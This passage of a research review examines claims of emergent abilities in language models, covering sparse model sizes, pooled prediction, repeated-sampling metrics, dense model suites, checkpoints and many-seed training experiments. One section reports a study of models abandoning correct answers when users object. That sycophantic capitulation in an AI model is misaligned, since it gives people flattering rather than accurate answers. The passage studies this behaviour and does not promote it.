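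The amount of training data also changes at that point. The models with 8.6 billion and 29 billion parameters were each trained on 132 billion tokens. The next model, with 69 billion parameters, was trained on 292 billion, and the largest on 674 billion. Training compute therefore grows 5.2-fold across the gap where arithmetic appears, the family's largest step in compute except for the one between its two smallest models. A version of the 69-billion-parameter model trained on 132 billion tokens would show how much of the rise comes from size, but the list doesn't include one.

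Several other abilities appear at about the same point. Wei and colleagues report similar rises for transliterating phonetic symbols, unscrambling words and answering questions in Persian. They also report that three techniques begin to help LaMDA models at 68 billion parameters: training on instructions, writing out the steps of a mathematical problem, and sampling several answers to choose the most common. These abilities may need about the same scale, or they may all reflect something particular to one model, such as its larger training set or its seed.

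The choice of metric does not fully explain the LaMDA results. On three tasks that require a written answer, including arithmetic, cross-entropy loss starts to fall faster at the same point as the error rate. Performance on three such tasks also rises sharply under every available metric, including those that give partial credit. Something about the larger model therefore changed quickly. The evidence can't separate the effects of parameters, training data and chance, but it shows that an ability can still appear abruptly in a family with fairly narrow gaps between model sizes.

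### What Wei's reply saves

Wei responds to the objection about too few model sizes by arguing that the rise in a curve can't be predicted from its flat part. He contrasts this with GPT-4, whose loss on some tests could be predicted from models trained with about a thousandth of the compute. He writes that other behaviours "are not predictable even with 2x less compute".

GPT-3's arithmetic scores are an example of this. The model with 13 billion parameters used 1.9 times as much compute as the one with 6.7 billion. For three-digit addition with 50 worked examples, the smooth curve fitted to the models with 2.7 and 6.7 billion parameters forecasts a score of 1.0% at 13 billion, but the actual score was 8.4%. For two-digit addition, also with 50 examples, the forecast is 14% and the actual score was 55.5%. Someone who had only the smaller models' accuracy would have missed the start of both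 rises.

But the same data also limit the argument, because once the 13-billion-parameter model had scored 8.4%, the curve gave a forecast of 82% for the 175-billion-parameter model, which actually scored 80.4%. The start of the rise was much harder to predict than the rest. If OpenAI had gone straight from 6.7 to 175 billion parameters, the one low score that made this forecast possible would not exist. Predictability therefore also depends on the spacing between model sizes, since a wide gap can hide the early part of a rise that researchers could use to forecast the rest.

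Wei accepts that the curve may be smooth, which gives up discontinuity, one of the four claims about emergent abilities. Wei's argument about prediction doesn't depend on steepness either, because an ability could stay flat for a long time, start improving without warning, and then need a hundredfold increase in scale to reach its ceiling. The evidence that two-digit addition improves steeply comes from its scores, not from this argument.

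Small models can be said to lack an ability only in the sense that their scores are too low to matter in practice. On three-digit addition, GPT-3's six smallest models got 3, 9, 6, 11, 15 and 18 answers right out of 2,000. These scores look flat on a plot but rise slightly overall, which might reflect better guessing or a weak form of the ability.

The reply defends the claim of unpredictability best, at least for forecasts that extrapolate accuracy from models scoring near the floor. It does not rule out forecasts from other measurements. Wei says it is an open question whether smoother metrics could predict exact-match scores, and that finding one that did would be very significant. The forecasts by Ruan and colleagues weaken the general claim of unpredictability, but they still needed some models that scored above the floor.

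His best examples are tasks on which performance gets worse over several model sizes before it improves. Extrapolating from the smaller models then predicts further decline, and adding more sizes within the falling range would only make that wrong forecast more confident. A decline over several neighbouring sizes is also harder to attribute to seed variance than a single low score. Similarly, writing out steps before answering makes small models do worse than answering directly, but makes large models do much better.

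### Thresholds claimed since then

Researchers still infer thresholds from only a few model sizes. In *A Capitulation Direction Emerges With Scale and Is Causally Load-Bearing* (November 2026), Aamir and Bin Adil studied what happens inside a model when it abandons a correct answer because the user objects. They looked for a direction in the model's internal activations that separates these cases from those in which it keeps its answer. They measured the separation by AUROC, which is 0.5 for chance and 1 for perfect separation. Before collecting data, they decided to count a direction as usable if it scored at least 0.70 and also passed a test against shuffled labels.

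Aamir and Bin Adil tested five Qwen2.5 models, with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters, and three Llama models, with 1 to 8 billion. Only the three models with more than 3 billion parameters passed. They describe the result as "a threshold rather than a trend". Among the Qwen models, the score rose from 0.617 at 3 billion parameters to 0.778 at 7 billion, then fell to 0.720 at 14 billion.

Fixing the standard in advance prevents researchers from choosing one that makes the result look sharp, but any score that rises from below 0.70 to above it must cross the line somewhere, even at a constant rate. Aamir and Bin Adil acknowledge that the underlying measure is continuous and climbs gradually in Llama. The fall between the two largest Qwen models is more than a third as large as the rise before it. Aamir and Bin Adil suggest that the direction may have stopped improving or that the larger model's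 test had less statistical power. Seed variance could also contribute. If the 7-billion-parameter model had scored 0.720 like the larger one, the rise would have been 0.10 instead of 0.16, and the case for a threshold would look weaker.

The models' behaviour changed smoothly over the same sizes. In the smallest Qwen model, objections changed answers from correct to wrong five times as often as from wrong to correct, and this ratio fell steadily to 0.7 in the largest. The paper concludes that the internal direction and the behaviour are separate phenomena. That may be right, but one of the two measures has a pass mark, which makes its changes look more abrupt.

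Some claims rely on even fewer model sizes. *The Geometry of Thought* (Anderson, 2026) reports "phase transitions" in how models represent reasoning, based on just two models, with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters. For legal reasoning, the number of dimensions needed to describe most of the variation in the models' internal states fell from 501 to 274. Anderson accepts that telling a sharp transition from a smooth one would require intermediate sizes. The two models also come from different releases, Llama 3 and Llama 3.1, so they differ in more than size.

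A curve fitted to little data can still give a precise-looking threshold. Steele and Katz (2026), in *Scaling Trends for Multi-Hop Contextual Reasoning in Mid-Scale Language Models*, estimated a threshold of about 50 billion parameters for a task that requires combining facts from different parts of a text. They fitted an S-shaped curve to four data points: three from their own models, which use 8, 12 and 13 billion parameters at a time, and one from earlier work on a 70-billion-parameter model. The curve itself has four parameters, so no data were left to test it. Scores also didn't rise with size among their own models. When several copies of a model worked together, the 8-billion-parameter model solved 80% of the problems and the 13-billion-parameter model solved 20%. Steele and Katz call the threshold "highly speculative" and say that testing it would require models between 30 and 70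 billion parameters.

Combining several model families gives more data points but mixes the effect of size with differences in training. *Benchmarking LLM-Guided Control-Plane Policies for Backend Fault Isolation in HAProxy* (2026) tested whether models could direct internet traffic away from failing servers, and placed a "capability threshold" near 3 billion active parameters (those a model uses for each token). Models above that size, from several developers, reduced server errors by about 88%, while smaller ones were unreliable and sometimes made matters much worse. The consistent results above the threshold make it useful for choosing a model. But the smaller models come from different families and generations, so the result does not show how performance would change with size within one family.

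*Delulu* (2026), a benchmark for detecting invented code, suggests a threshold between 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters because the score rises from 43.6% to 64.7% between those sizes. The 0.5-billion model is the smallest Qwen model tested, so the results show no flat stretch before the rise. The larger models score 76.7% at 3 billion parameters, 71.1% at 7 billion, 81.5% at 14 billion and 84.5% at 32 billion. This looks more like gradual improvement with diminishing returns and one drop, at 7 billion, than a threshold. The drop appears on all four of the benchmark's metrics, but the results come from a single-seed run, and the paper does not try to explain the drop without repeating the test with more seeds.

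## What appears when the gaps are filled

The direct way to test a claimed threshold is to train models at the missing sizes. Few people can do this for the models behind the famous jumps, because most of their training recipes are private and the largest models are very expensive to train. Researchers have instead pooled public models from many families, sampled far more answers from each model, trained suites of small models at closely spaced sizes, and tested large models partway through training. The calculations below from published scores are original unless a source is credited.

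### Pooling 77 models

Ruan and colleagues collected 77 public models from 21 families. When the models are sorted by training compute, each one up to about 1.3 × 10²⁴ FLOPs used less than twice as much compute as the one before it. But some families score much higher than others for the same amount of compute. On MMLU, the exam used for several of the 2022 thresholds, the 66-billion-parameter model in Meta's OPT family scored 27%, barely better than guessing. The smallest Qwen1.5 model, with 0.5 billion parameters, scored 39% with a tenth of the training compute.

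The study therefore replaced compute with a measure of capability. Each model had scores on eight standard benchmarks, which covered general knowledge, common sense, mathematics, programming and truthfulness. Principal component analysis finds the weighted sum of these scores that varies most between models, then a second weighted sum that captures as much of the remaining variation as possible, and so on. The first component accounted for nearly 80% of the variation and the first three for about 97%, so three numbers could replace the eight scores with little loss of information.

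The next step was to fit an S-shaped curve, or sigmoid, that converts the three numbers into an error rate on a new task:

error = h / (1 + e^−(α + β₁S₁ + β₂S₂ + β₃S₃))

Here S₁, S₂ and S₃ are a model's capability scores, the β values are their weights, and α moves the curve sideways. The remaining parameter, h, is the error rate of a model with no ability and must lie between 0.8 and 1. To make the plots readable, Ruan and colleagues converted each model's combined score into the compute that a Llama-2 model would need to match it.

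The researchers fitted the curve to the 47 models that used no more training compute than the 7-billion-parameter Llama-2, then used it to predict the scores of the other 30. Their main test used four BIG-Bench tasks that Wei and colleagues had called emergent: three-digit subtraction, two-digit multiplication, unscrambling words and answering questions in Persian. Many of the 47 models were already close to perfect on the arithmetic tasks, which would have made prediction trivial, so for those tasks the researchers cut the compute limit to a quarter and removed GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, from the benchmarks.

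Performance on all four tasks followed smooth S-curves, and curves fitted to the weaker models accurately predicted how the stronger ones would perform. The researchers published their fitted formulas in May 2024. That September they tested them on 20 newer models, including the 405-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, and the predictions were still accurate.

### How much of the smoothness comes from the method

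The evidence for a gradual rise is the models that score partway up the curve, not the curve itself, because a sigmoid is always smooth and can be made as steep as needed to fit the data. If every model family jumped from the lowest score to the highest, each at a different point, the pooled data would have scores only at the top and bottom. The fitted curve would then show the share of families that had jumped, and it could not accurately predict an individual model's score in the middle of the range. Ruan and colleagues report accurate predictions, which is evidence against such jumps, at least where they had models in that range.

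The horizontal axis raises a harder problem because the capability measure is made of benchmark scores. A benchmark and a task could both jump at the same model size and still form a smooth curve when plotted against each other. The study addresses this by reporting that, within each family, the first component rises in a straight line with the logarithm of compute, with an R² above 0.9 (1 would be a perfect line). This is good evidence of smooth growth in families with many sizes, such as OPT and Pythia, but weak evidence in a family with only three. For example, scores of 0, 0 and 1 for Llama-2's models of 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters would give an R² of 0.93, even though that jump is as abrupt as three points can show.

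The raw MMLU scores in the study's appendix avoid both problems because they involve no fitted curve and can be compared with actual model size.

| Family | Parameters (billions) | MMLU scores |
|---|---|---|
| Falcon | 7, 40, 180 | 28%, 57%, 70% |
| Llama | 7, 13, 33, 65 | 36%, 48%, 58%, 64% |
| Qwen1.5 | 0.5, 1.8, 4, 7, 14, 32, 72 | 39%, 47%, 57%, 62%, 69%, 74%, 77% |

Falcon's score rises from near guessing to 57% between its first two sizes, which on its own would look like another sudden jump. Llama has more sizes in that range, and they score 36%, 48% and 58%. Qwen1.5 has seven sizes, and its score never rises more than 10 points from one size to the next. These results don't prove that a 20-billion-parameter Falcon model would have scored about 45%, because the families were trained on different data. The smallest Qwen1.5 model already scores well above the 25% expected from guessing,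 so the family shows a gradual climb but not how it began.

Predictions from training compute alone were much worse on the four BIG-Bench tasks, and predictions from model size were worse still. The study shows that developers can often predict a model's score on a supposedly emergent task from its scores on standard benchmarks. But to predict the size at which a planned model will gain the ability, they must also know how quickly benchmark scores rise with size in that model family.

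Ruan and colleagues also tried to make predictions from compute within a single model family. They found that accurate extrapolation typically needed at least five models and was unreliable even then. They tested Qwen1.5 on non-arithmetic tasks and OPT on arithmetic tasks, and for each family the forecast was accurate on one task and poor on another.

The pooled method also has weaknesses. It missed the trend on transliterating phonetic symbols, perhaps because none of the benchmarks measures anything similar. Few of the weaker models scored above chance on the Persian questions, which left a wide range of plausible predictions. The check on newer models was probably easiest for the strongest of them, since a curve that levels off at 100% will predict high scores for any model far to the right. However, the method did not depend on one particular split between weaker and stronger models.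 When the researchers varied the split, three components beat compute and model size in seven of eight comparisons.

The study makes a discontinuity look unlikely for the tasks it covers. It doesn't establish how steep the rise is, because a rise that is gradual in Llama-2-equivalent compute could span a narrower or wider range of parameter counts in another model family.

### Success rates near 1 in 100,000

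While pooling adds points along the horizontal axis, the PassUntil method in *Predicting Emergent Abilities with Infinite Resolution Evaluation* makes each point more accurate on the vertical axis. A model answers the same question repeatedly, with some randomness in its choice of tokens, until it has given r correct answers. If that takes K attempts, its estimated success rate is r/K. For example, if r is 1 and the model first succeeds on its 500th attempt, the estimate is 0.2%.

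The researchers set r to 1 or 2 and usually stopped after 100,000 attempts. Easy questions take few attempts, so most of the computing time goes to the hard ones, on which a model would score zero in an ordinary test.

PassUntil's estimates are rough when the success rate is very low. The paper proves that r/K is the maximum likelihood estimate, the value that makes the observed result most probable, but it can still be too high on average. If the true rate is 1 in 100,000 and r is 1, the average estimate is about eleven times too high, because an occasional early success produces a very large overestimate. The lowest points on a PassUntil curve are therefore better evidence that a model sometimes succeeds than of how often it does.

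The paper applied the method to two series of models, one trained on code and the other on a mixture of code and text. Each series had seven models, ranging from 0.03 to 2.4 billion parameters, with each model about three times as large as the previous one at the small end and 1.6 times at the large end. One of the tests was Emoji Movie, in which a model has to name a film from a row of emojis, and which the BIG-Bench team had presented as an example of an emergent ability. The 2.4-billion-parameter model succeeded on 0.26% of attempts, close to the 0.24% predicted by a power-law curve fitted to the six smaller models. With one attempt at each of the 41 questions, it would have scored zero about nine times in ten.

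Success rates on individual problems show improvement that is missing from the ordinary score. On one easy programming problem, the success rate rose from 0.4% in the smallest model to 80% in the 1.5-billion-parameter one. On a harder problem, the three smallest models never succeeded, and the next three succeeded 0.06%, 0.19% and 0.81% of the time. With one attempt per model, all six would almost certainly have failed the harder problem, making it look impossible even though the success rate was rising quickly across the last three.

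A model can occasionally succeed at a task by chance, so a tiny success rate doesn't always show ability. The researchers removed 9 of the original 50 Emoji Movie questions because the film titles were common words, such as "it", which models could produce by accident. Large and small models had similar success rates on these questions. PassUntil also doesn't work for multiple-choice tests, where guessing succeeds so often that it hides small improvements, so researchers can't use it to look for weak knowledge in the models that scored at chance on MMLU.

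Better measurement mainly tests whether small models lack an ability, while testing more model sizes shows how steeply performance rises. If the Emoji Movie test had used one attempt per question, adding model sizes between 0.03 and 2.4 billion parameters would mostly have added more zeros. On three-digit addition, however, the two largest GPT-3 models both scored well above zero, so a million more questions would have left the gap between them as it was. Only a model of intermediate size could have shown how performance changed between those two sizes.

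Because the PassUntil study had both, it could detect the faster-than-power-law rises on tasks with unusual patterns. One such task is to rewrite a date such as 2015-10-22 as !10!22!2015! after seeing four examples. Performance on this task improved steadily from the smallest model onwards, while the curves for other tasks were more irregular. The paper fitted the accelerating curves only after the fact, so removing the apparent gap between zero and success did not make these abilities predictable.

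### Suites with closely spaced sizes

Several research groups have since released suites of models with many sizes, and *DataDecide* (Magnusson, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) is one of the densest. It has 14 sizes between 4 million and 1 billion parameters, each trained on 25 collections of text with three seeds, for a total of 1,050 models. The widest gap, between the models labelled 20 million and 60 million, is threefold, so a smooth rise half a decade wide would always include at least one size. A rise only a quarter of a decade wide, placed at random within the range, would fall between two sizes about 13% of the time, compared with 75% if the sizes were spaced tenfold apart.

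The drawback of DataDecide is that its models are small. The largest took about 7 × 10²⁰ FLOPs to train, while the GPT-3 model at which accuracy on three-digit addition began to rise took about 2.3 × 10²², or 33 times as much. Magnusson and colleagues also chose ten multiple-choice tests that suit small models, and their models did better than guessing on nine of them. They wanted to find out whether small models can be used to predict which training text will produce the best large one, and were not looking for sudden abilities.

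On HellaSwag, SocialIQA and WinoGrande, three tests of common sense, its curves for decision accuracy nevertheless stayed flat as compute increased and then began to climb. Decision accuracy is the share of pairs of text collections for which the smaller models correctly identify the one that will give the better billion-parameter model. It measures how useful the small models are for choosing between collections, not how well they do the task. Magnusson and colleagues explain that two collections can be told apart only when the difference between their scores is larger than the random variation between training runs. Decision accuracy can therefore stay flat and then climb while the task scores rise gradually.

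The study also predicted the task scores of the billion-parameter models by fitting one curve from compute to loss and another from loss to accuracy, using all the smaller sizes. The predictions were off by 3.1 percentage points on average. For comparison, scores at the billion-parameter size had a standard deviation of up to 2 points between seeds for some text collections. Most scores were therefore fairly close to the predictions, but the largest models had only 1.7 times as many parameters as the next size down, and an average over ten tests could hide a jump in one of them.

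A dense grid can still give a poor forecast. When the researchers left out the loss and fitted accuracy directly to compute with a similar formula, the average error was 42 points. The models were the same, so the difference came entirely from how the researchers described the curve.

Changing the metric helped on some tasks but not others. On two programming tests, the small models solved too few problems for their accuracy to be useful for choosing training text. When the researchers instead used the probability that a model gave to the correct answer, decision accuracy rose from a trivial level to about 80%. The same change brought no such gain on two mathematics tests. Decision accuracy on those tests reached 80% only when the researchers also judged the large models by probability instead of accuracy, which changes the prediction target.

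In *Gemstones*, McLeish, Kirchenbauer and colleagues (2025) varied the shape of their models as well as the size. Their 22 models cluster around only five sizes (50 million, 100 million, 500 million, 1 billion and 2 billion parameters), with a fivefold gap between the second and third. Within each group, some models have many narrow layers and others have a few wide ones.

At about the same training compute, the deeper models tended to score higher on benchmarks. A jump between two sizes in an ordinary model family could therefore be partly due to a change in shape. Gemstones cannot show whether this happened in any well-known case, because McLeish and colleagues averaged their benchmark scores and fitted smooth curves to the averages. An average over several tasks can rise gradually even if the score on each task jumps at a different point.

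Suites also differ in whether training data grows with model size. *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models* (2026) reports that Pythia models of every size were trained on the same 300 billion tokens, while the newer Delphi suite uses from 1.2 billion to 160 billion tokens. DataDecide uses about 100 tokens per parameter, so its training data doubles when model size doubles. An ability that depends on both will therefore rise over a narrower range of parameters in DataDecide than in Pythia. Two dense grids of model sizes could give different transition widths for the same task and both be right.

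Delphi extends to 9.7 billion parameters, with three seeds at that size, so it is more promising for studying abilities that small models lack. *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models* used it to study how much training runs disagree. Testing the 2022 claims directly would require a suite like this whose model sizes span a well-known rise in ability, with each task scored separately. LaMDA's 13 sizes come closest among the original families, but the training data varies between them.

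### Checkpoints as a scale axis

Developers save copies of a model, called checkpoints, during training. Gemstones includes one for every 2 billion training tokens, or more than 4,000 in all. Plotting the performance of checkpoints against training progress gives a far denser curve than plotting only finished models, without extra training.

The original definition of emergence allows more than one measure of scale. Wei and colleagues plotted performance mainly against training compute, and found similar curves when they used the number of parameters, because most model families increased both together. They added that no single quantity captures every aspect of scale. Checkpoints from a single run separate compute from parameters, because compute increases during training while the number of parameters stays fixed.

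*Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) measures scale by pretraining loss, the average cross-entropy loss on ordinary text. This loss falls as a model gets bigger or trains for longer, and it tracked performance better than either size or compute did. On tasks with emergent abilities, performance rose sharply once the loss fell below a threshold, even on continuous metrics. This is some of the best evidence that some sharp bends remain even with continuous metrics and closely spaced measurements of scale.

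But a bend that looks sharp when performance is plotted against loss can look gradual when it is plotted against compute. If loss were proportional to compute to the power of -0.05, for instance, a 5% drop in loss would require 2.8 times as much compute. According to the study, losses from models trained on different text also can't be compared directly, so a threshold measured in one model family does not carry over to another.

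*Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning* (2024) likewise plotted performance against loss, using all the intermediate checkpoints of OpenLLaMA models with 3, 7 and 13 billion parameters. It fitted the rise on MMLU and GSM8K with a flat line followed by a sloping one, and treated the corner where they meet as the point of emergence. This formula assumes a corner and the curve used by Ruan and colleagues assumes none, so neither choice is evidence about whether a corner exists. The paper also says the corner's location is likely to be quite uncertain, partly because scores vary between checkpoints.

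Checkpoints can show how an ability develops during training, but an early checkpoint of a large model is a poor substitute for a finished small one. In DataDecide, the 150-million-parameter model trained on 15 billion tokens. The billion-parameter model has used the same compute after 1.9 billion tokens, less than 2% of the way through its training. By then it has trained on 1.6 tokens per parameter, compared with about 100 for the finished small model. If both fail at a task, the large model may need more text while the small one may need more parameters.

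The learning rate, which controls how far each update changes the parameters, adds another difference. Developers usually lower it towards the end of training, and the loss falls as they do. *Predicting Emergent Abilities with Infinite Resolution Evaluation* reports that a common schedule works best when it ends exactly at the final training step. A checkpoint from halfway through was saved before most of the learning rate reduction, so it tends to be worse than a model whose developers planned to stop there.

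For this reason, Magnusson and colleagues fitted their curve from compute to loss using only models at the end of training. But they found that intermediate checkpoints were as good as finished models with the same compute for choosing between text collections. Comparing two checkpoints at the same stage can be fair even if neither matches a finished model. An emergence claim needs more than a fair comparison, because it depends on the actual scores at different sizes.

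One solution is to train at a constant learning rate, then lower the rate in a separate run from each chosen checkpoint. McLeish and colleagues did this every 10 billion tokens for the first 100 billion, and estimated how quickly the best model size grows with compute. One fitting method gave an exponent of 0.46 for the original checkpoints, 0.60 for those with a lowered learning rate, and 0.80 for only the original checkpoints after 120 billion tokens. A second method gave 0.70, 0.70 and 0.75, which vary much less. These exponents describe loss, not abilities, but they show that even with thousands of checkpoints, the answer can depend on which ones the researcher includes.

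Even the order in which abilities appear can depend on whether training progress is counted in updates or tokens. *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining* (2025) studied attention heads that find an earlier occurrence of the current token and copy what came after it. These heads appeared after about 20,000 updates with batches of 16 sequences of 64 tokens, and after about 800 updates with batches of 512 sequences of 1,024 tokens. The model with larger batches needed far fewer updates but more tokens, about 430 million compared with about 21 million. Bigger models often train with bigger batches, and in DataDecide the batch size rises with model size from 32 sequences to 704. Comparing models of different sizes at the same training step can therefore create or hide a difference in when they learn something.

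*Coupled Scaling* (2026) ran into several of these problems when it reanalysed published curves of emerging abilities. Its four sets of curves came from three model families and differed simultaneously in model size, training recipe, choice of checkpoints and testing method. Results based on the steepest part of each curve changed when the analysis used different checkpoints or left out a model. The study concluded that the published curves could not show what caused the differences in timing, and that a direct test would have to repeat the training with different seeds.

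That last requirement applies to every use of checkpoints. All checkpoints from one run share the same initial weights and order of training text. If that run happens to learn a skill late, every earlier checkpoint will lack it, and the long flat stretch will look like strong evidence even though it comes from only one run.

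## Experiments that train hundreds of runs at each size

Measuring the role of chance takes many training runs at each size, which is too expensive with large language models. Zhao and colleagues did it with small ones, training up to 250 models of each size with different random seeds, and presented the results at the machine learning conference ICML in 2026. An earlier version, *Distributional Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (Zhao, Qin and colleagues, 2025), describes much of the same work. Calculations below without a named source were done for this report.

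### Counting and adding beyond the training length

The models were transformers, the type of neural network behind most language models. In the counting task, a model receives two numbers and must write every number from the first to the second. Given 5 and 9, it should write 5, 6, 7, 8, 9. In the addition task, it adds two long numbers and writes the answer backwards, starting with the units, as people do on paper. A label before each digit marks its position. According to Zhao and colleagues, earlier research had found that with these two aids, transformers can add numbers 10 to 15 digits longer than any they trained on.

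Both tests measure exact-match accuracy on problems longer than those in the training data. The counting models were trained on sequences of up to 30 numbers and tested on sequences of 60, and the addition models were trained on up to 35 digits and tested on 40. A model can be almost perfect at the training lengths and still fail these tests if what it learned works only at those lengths.

The researchers trained 250 models of each size on counting and 200 on addition. They made the models wider by adding attention heads to each layer, or deeper by adding layers. The counting models had 1 to 16 heads per layer or 1 to 8 layers, and the addition models had 1 to 12 of either.

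A transformer has roughly 12Ld² parameters, excluding its vocabulary tables, where L is the number of layers and d is the number of values it stores for each token. In the four-layer counting models, d was 64 times the number of attention heads, so the eight sizes ranged from about 0.2 million to 50 million parameters. Each size with more than four heads was at most 2.25 times as large as the one before, which is closer spacing than in most published model families.

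### Seeds 93 and 205

Zhao and colleagues first plotted the counting results in the usual way, with one seed across all sizes. They used the BIG-Bench formula for abruptness, and a matching one for steadiness, to find the most extreme of the 250 seeds. With seed 93, accuracy stays low and then jumps between two neighbouring sizes, while with seed 205 it climbs steadily, even though the training data and settings were the same.

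Histograms of all the runs at the two sizes on either side of seed 93's jump show a low cluster and a high cluster of scores at each size. Seed 93 was in the low cluster at the smaller size and the high cluster at the larger one, so its curve jumps. A curve is steady when all its points come from the same cluster and that cluster shifts gradually.

These two curves are the extremes, so they show how far apart single-run results can be, but not what a typical curve looks like. Each curve is a series of separate draws, so the numbers 93 and 205 don't stand for lucky or unlucky recipes.

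On the addition task, the researchers compared several summaries of the 200 scores at each size. The most common score jumps from low to high at a certain size, much like a published emergence curve. The mean score, the share of successful runs (defined as those with more than 20% accuracy), and the average score of those successful runs all rise gradually. The one exception is the step from two layers to three.

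The 20% pass mark does little harm here, though it may look like the kind of cutoff that Schaeffer and colleagues warned about. The scores form two clusters with few runs in between, so a somewhat higher or lower mark would give nearly the same share of passing runs.

Zhao and colleagues argue that published curves jump because a single run, or the average of a few, will probably be close to the most common score. This is right for a single run whenever one cluster of scores is much larger than the other, but it is less convincing for averages. If half of all runs succeed, three runs will include both successes and failures three times out of four. Their average will then be about a third or two-thirds of the way between the two clusters, where hardly any individual run scores.

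### How a gradual change in luck draws a step

When runs either succeed or fail, the mean score at a given size is

mean = pS + (1 − p)F

where p is the success probability, S is the average score of the successful runs and F is the average score of the failures. If half the runs succeed with an average of 90%, and the others average 2%, the mean is 46%.

Suppose a developer trains one model at each of five sizes, and the probabilities of a successful run, from the smallest size to the largest, are 0, 0.2, 0.5, 0.8 and 1. For simplicity, suppose a successful run scores 100% and a failed run scores 0%. The average scores over many runs would be 0%, 20%, 50%, 80% and 100%, which is close to a straight line. But each of the developer's five runs scores either 0% or 100%.

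| Shape of the curve | Scores at the five sizes (%) | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| One step, after the first size | 0, 100, 100, 100, 100 | 0.2 × 0.5 × 0.8 = 8% |
| One step, after the second size | 0, 0, 100, 100, 100 | 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.8 = 32% |
| One step, after the third size | 0, 0, 0, 100, 100 | 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.8 = 32% |
| One step, after the fourth size | 0, 0, 0, 0, 100 | 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.2 = 8% |
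| At least one reversal | for example 0, 0, 100, 0, 100 | 20% |

Four in five developers would see a single clean step and would have good reason to report a threshold. If two laboratories each ran the experiment and both found a clean step, they would place it at different sizes about two-thirds of the time. They might then look for the cause in their data or architecture, even though their results differed only by chance.

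Adding sizes exposes this kind of step differently from one caused by wide gaps between sizes. If the curve is smooth and runs hardly vary, a model trained at a missing size scores between its neighbours, but if runs split into two clusters, it scores at the floor or the ceiling, and the curve starts to jump back and forth between them. With nine intermediate sizes whose success probabilities rise from 0.1 to 0.9 in increments of 0.1, only 19% of single-run curves would have one clean step, and the rest would reverse at least once. A single run at each of many closely spaced sizes can therefore give a good hint about which cause produced the step, even though it can't measure the success probability at any one size.

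The same pattern also appears when the number of training examples varies instead of model size. *Replica Fragmentation and Glassy Dynamics in Parity Learning* (2026) trained transformers on different numbers of examples to determine whether certain sets of bits contain an odd or even number of ones. The share of runs that reached 80% accuracy rose over a broad range of training-set sizes, while individual successful runs could change abruptly. The paper attributes the breadth of that range to runs making the change at different points.

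The mixture formula also helps explain drops in mean accuracy. On the counting task, as the four-layer models became wider, mean accuracy first fell and then recovered. The success probability followed the same pattern, but the successful runs kept getting better. With made-up numbers, if the success probability drops from 0.6 to 0.4 while the successful runs improve from 80% to 90%, and failures score zero, the mean drops from 48% to 36%. Someone who saw only the mean would miss that, although fewer of the wider models learn to count, those that do are better at it.

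Language models show similar curves. Zhao and colleagues point to a public contest to find tasks on which larger models do worse. On most of the winning tasks, performance recovered when other researchers tested even larger models. It is unknown whether a falling success probability caused those dips, because finding out would require training large models repeatedly.

### Do the clusters come from the metric?

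Exact match could split one cluster of runs into two. Suppose the models from two runs are almost certain of every correct token except the hardest, to which one gives a probability of 0.45 and the other 0.55. If a single wrong token has the rest of the probability, the first model's answer is marked wrong and the second's right, although the models are nearly the same.

Zhao and colleagues therefore replaced accuracy with a continuous measure. For each test problem, they took the highest loss on any token of the correct answer, then averaged these losses across problems. In the example above, the two models would have losses of 0.80 and 0.60, so clusters caused only by the cutoff would merge. On the addition task, the clusters mostly remained, with the loss forming two clusters at the sizes where accuracy did. An earlier version of the analysis used the probability of the least likely correct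 token instead, and found two clusters at many sizes on both tasks.

The researchers also used the dip test, which checks for more than one cluster without relying on the look of a histogram. It finds the single-peaked distribution closest to the observed scores and measures the largest distance between the two. If chance would rarely produce such a large distance, a single cluster is an unlikely explanation. The test can't show that there are exactly two clusters, and it easily misses a very small one, such as four successes among 200 runs.

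A measure based on the worst token is still harsh. If a model gives 59 of 60 correct numbers a probability of 0.99 and the remaining one 0.01, its worst-token loss is 4.6, but its average loss per token is only 0.09. Two runs could therefore differ a lot on the first measure and very little on the second. The check rules out the right-or-wrong cutoff as the source of the clusters, but the clusters may still depend on judging a long answer by its weakest part, which is a reasonable way to judge counting and addition.

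### The smallest size that can learn the task

One change in these experiments does look sudden. At the smallest sizes, every addition run fails on the longer problems. As soon as models reach three layers, or two heads per layer, some runs score far above the rest, with a wide gap between the two groups, instead of all runs improving gradually with size.

Zhao and colleagues used the Wasserstein distance to measure how far the distribution of scores at each size was from the distribution at the largest size. This distance depends on how much of one distribution would have to move, and how far, to turn it into the other. It fell most sharply early on, when the cluster of high scores first appeared. The distribution was changing only gradually by the time success became more likely than failure and the most common score jumped.

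They interpret the early change as the minimum capacity for the task, the smallest size at which any run can learn it. A related result on counting supports this. Models with a single layer were nearly perfect at the lengths used in training, but none could count to the longer length at any width, so extra width evidently doesn't make up for a missing layer.

Over a range of sizes, some runs had the ability and others with the same recipe did not, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that abilities emerge at a fixed threshold. A typical single-run curve jumps roughly at the size where success becomes more likely than failure, but models well below that size can already learn the task. Published thresholds could therefore be too high, both for this reason and because of wide gaps between the sizes tested.

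The findings are equally hard to explain as an effect of the metric. If the metric had caused the jumps, a continuous measure would have turned them into gradual slopes, but most of them remain because the successful and unsuccessful runs learned different things. The probability that a run succeeds does change smoothly, but rescoring the outputs of one model can't show this.

Whether success becomes possible suddenly at the minimum capacity is less certain. Going from one head to two doubles the width and roughly quadruples the number of parameters, one of the widest gaps on the grid. Success might become possible anywhere in that gap, and its probability might already have risen some way by two heads. The step from two layers to three is only a 1.5-fold increase and can't be divided further. But even there, no successes in 200 runs would be compatible with a success probability of up to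 about 1.5% at 95% confidence, so a minimum capacity is only the smallest size at which a run has been seen to succeed.

It also depends on how long the runs last. The counting models trained for up to 10,000 steps and the addition models for up to 30,000, and Zhao and colleagues report that all of them had stopped improving on problems of the length they were trained on. Some of the failed runs might still have learned the general rule with more training.

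### Why larger networks might be luckier

The experiments show that success often becomes more likely with size, but they don't show why. Zhao and colleagues cite a possible reason from *Pareto Frontiers in Neural Feature Learning* (Edelman, Goel and colleagues, 2023), which studies a puzzle called sparse parity. A light bulb is connected to n switches, but only k of them work, and flipping any of those k always switches the light on or off. A network has to learn to predict the light from examples of switch positions and whether the bulb was lit. This is hard because knowing only some of the k switches doesn't help predict the light, so the data look like noise until the network has found all of them.

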